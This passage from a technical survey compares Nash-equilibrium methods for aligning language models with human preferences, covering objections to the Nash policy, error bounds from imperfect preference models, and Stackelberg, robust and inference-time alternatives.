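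### Objections to the Nash policy as a goal

Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that the Nash policy's randomness is undesirable where users need consistency. Liu, Long and colleagues see the randomness as an advantage because it preserves minority preferences instead of collapsing onto one answer.

When three equal groups have preferences among answers A, B and C that form a cycle, the Nash policy gives every user their first, second and third choices equally often. A policy that always answers A produces the same average satisfaction, but one group always gets its favourite and another always gets its last choice. The Nash policy's protection of minorities also depends on the cycle. If 51% of people prefer A to B and there are no other competing answers, it always answers A.

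The 50% guarantee also looks weak, although no policy can guarantee more. It ignores how strongly people prefer one response to another, and its value depends on how strong the cycle is. When three responses form a cycle and each person ranks them consistently, at least one of the three majorities is no larger than two thirds, so some fixed response loses to its strongest rival at most two thirds of the time. Longer cycles can be worse. If ten equal groups rank ten responses, with each group's ranking rotated one place from the previous group's, every fixed response loses to some rival 90% of the time.

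A more serious objection is that the policy is only as good as the preference model. In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) compute an equilibrium from samples of the base policy and prove that its duality gap is at most 3εC. Here ε is the root-mean-square error of the model's win probabilities on pairs from the base policy, and C is one divided by the probability of the base policy's rarest response. They also construct cases in which a gap of order εC is unavoidable. In the three-response game, the starting policy gives C = 5, so an error of 0.05 allows a duality gap of 0.75, or an exploitability gap of 0.375, which is worse than the starting policy's actual gap of 0.14. For a language model, C is so large that the bound is vacuous.

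One reply is to look for the errors before training exploits them. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) train one policy to write a response and another to write a rival response that makes several preference models disagree about which is better. People can then label these pairs. The trained policies found more reversed preferences than the untrained ones did, but a synthetic oracle supplied the "true" preferences. The method also misses errors that all the preference models share.

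Finally, updating the reference policy means the model is no longer kept close to a trusted one. COMAL's steady benchmark scores suggest that this doesn't harm general ability, but they don't show whether rare harmful answers become more common.

### Alternatives and what they give up

Pásztor and colleagues have the two policies take turns instead of playing simultaneously. A leader policy answers the prompt, then a follower policy receives that answer and is trained to produce a better one. The leader learns to give answers that are hard to improve on. Without a penalty, a deterministic solution always exists, because the follower receives the leader's actual answer and randomising gains the leader nothing.

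In the three-response game, the leader always answers c, the least exploitable fixed answer, so its exploitability gap is 0.30. With three nearly equal groups whose preferences form a cycle, it gives the largest group's favourite answer, so a tiny shift in the population can change its answer. Munos and colleagues criticised reward maximisers for the same abrupt change.

In return, users can explore different answers. Starting from A, the follower offers C, then B, so the user sees all three answers in the cycle. Independent draws from a uniform Nash policy take 5.5 answers on average to do the same. In experiments with models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the follower beat policies trained by RLHF and by Nash methods, though it had the advantage of seeing another answer first. The leader did about as well as the approximate Nash policy.

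*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* keeps simultaneous play but also lets the opponent alter the preference probabilities, within a fixed budget of KL divergence. The aim is to avoid "fragile consensus", the paper's term for a policy's reliance on majorities too slim to distinguish from noise. Turning a 51% majority into a tie takes a KL divergence of about 0.0002, while an 80% majority takes about 0.22. The robust policy therefore relies on the large majorities.

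The drawback is that the game is no longer symmetric, so the guaranteed win rate can fall below one half. Computing the worst case can also be intractable, so the algorithm solves a substitute game whose value is a lower bound on that of the original. In summarisation tests, outside judges preferred the robust policy to Nash-MD in five of six configurations.

Hosseini and colleagues' method leaves the model's weights unchanged. For each prompt, it draws N responses from the base policy, compares every pair with the preference model, and computes the equilibrium of the game over those responses. One version solves the game exactly by linear programming, and the other runs the optimistic two-step update. The second version returns the average policy, which is impractical when each policy is a large network but easy here because each policy is a list of N probabilities.

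This method works with models that developers can access only through an interface, and every answer comes from the base policy. On a summarisation dataset, it matched the win rate of a fine-tuned model. But it has to sample and compare answers again for every prompt, and with the figures from the three-response game, the theorem requires 74 samples and 2,701 comparisons each time. It will also rarely find a good answer that the base policy almost never gives.
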